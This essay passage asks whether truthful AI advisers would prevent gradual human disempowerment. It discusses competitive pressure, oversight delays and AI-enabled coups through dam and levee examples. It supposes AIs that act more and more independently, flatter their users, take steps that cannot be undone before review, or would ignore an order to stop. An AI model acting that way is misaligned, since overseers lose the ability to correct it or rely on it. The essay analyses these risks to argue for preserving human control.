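An obvious objection to this argument, discussed on Wiblin's podcast, is that if people own all the AIs, they also own the profits, so it isn't clear that they become poorer. The reply in the interview is that even an AI perfectly aligned with its owner would not prevent competition from becoming a race to the bottom.

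*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument for a different reason: such scenarios assume that progress in AI will continue without interruption. It is fair to question this, because the same scenarios expect AI to disrupt the societies that build it. People who are losing their livelihoods might vote to halt AI development, or strike while their work is still needed.

### Honest advisers

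Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the reply most relevant to truthful answers in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He asks how the people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if they had solved alignment. He argues that truthful, superintelligent assistants would tell them if they were heading for a catastrophe. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate and would meet repeatedly, and their AIs could help them find a deal.

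Davidson also expects people to keep their wealth. Those who own capital could have AIs invest it for them, which resembles the hope behind strategy stealing. He thinks the more likely danger is that a small group ends up with nearly all the power. He guesses that everybody losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

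Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is much more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that if people can't agree to pause AI development, they are even less likely to agree to limit its use, since every company and country that uses it more gains an advantage. He expects AIs to act more and more independently because owners who keep interfering will fall behind.

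Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's post that AIs may serve institutions rather than the people who nominally run them. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs from about the 13th century, when the king had a great deal of say over what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer has much say. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and later kings gave way partly because they knew about those executions.

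Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. A few hundred officials, executives and owners might find it much harder to agree than a few leaders would. Each country's AI might need to inspect the other's before trusting its promises, but neither country would let an AI it hadn't inspected look inside its own. People might also prefer AIs that flatter them, and a company might stop selling a truthful AI that made the company look bad. The few people who still used truthful AIs would then sound like troublemakers.

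He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still doubted that it described a large risk. AIs have to be truthful about things people can check, and he thought this truthfulness might carry over to things they can't. The point about flattery also matters less here, because the argument assumes truthful answers are available. The problems of agreement remain even if everybody has a truthful adviser and believes it.

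Honest AI advisers therefore offer the most hope to the most powerful people, who have something to bargain with and an obvious interest in staying alive. They offer less to a clerk who has lost his job. His AI could truthfully tell him that his vote will matter less in ten years and that the state will have less reason to look after him. He could join a union or a campaign, but he couldn't threaten to withdraw work that nobody needs. Even shares would protect him only while the state enforced his right to them. If he lived entirely on savings and lost them, he might have nothing left and no job with which to earn more.

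### Stopping a plan in time

The seventh premise also requires that people be able to act before it is too late. Suppose an AI opens the gates of a dam to make room for storm water. The released water takes 40 minutes to reach the lower bridge, and clearing the bridge takes an hour. If the AI gives a warning when it opens the gates, the warning will be true but 20 minutes too late.

People can ask for the forecast before anything happens, but waiting for approval takes time. If a plan has 30 steps and each review takes a day, the reviews add a month. If only three steps can't be undone, the residents could ask the AI which ones they are and review just those, adding only three days. A rival town that skipped the reviews would still finish earlier, so the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would discourage even this compromise. Mowshowitz expects companies to replace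 overseers who slow things down.

Refusing can also have worse consequences once a plan has started. Suppose the town has an old 4-metre levee, and the AI suggests demolishing it before anyone discusses a replacement. The mayor will accept a new levee of at most 6 metres while the old one stands, but she will accept 10 metres once it is gone. She can avoid being led to accept the higher levee by asking, before the demolition starts, which levee the AI would propose next and whether she would end up accepting it. If she learns this only after the demolition, refusing the new levee would leave the town with none.

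The modest claim relies on people's power to refuse, so they have to protect that power throughout a plan. They need to keep a tolerable fallback until its replacement is ready, and the AI must stop when they tell it to. Truthfulness doesn't guarantee that it will stop, because an AI could truthfully report that it would ignore the order.

### Who gets the answers

Suppose the 10-metre levee would send floodwater to a village downstream, and the AI truthfully tells the mayor that the water would ruin 50 houses there. The mayor can act on this answer, but she may decide that the damage is acceptable, and the villagers who would suffer it have no vote in the town.

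Truthful answers help anyone who can ask, including people with bad aims. A general could ask which officers would join a coup, or which power station to seize first. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) discusses the danger that a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI could use it to take control. An AI that only had to be truthful would have no reason to refuse to advise such a leader. To prevent this, the AI would need to be able to decline some questions, and somebody would have to choose which ones.

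Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* recommends giving several groups access to the most advanced systems, checking those systems for secret loyalties, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers. These measures would make it harder for one person to have sole access to good answers. With the same access as the mayor, the villagers could learn about the floodwater before the town started building. They could object, but would still need a court or regional government that could make the town listen.
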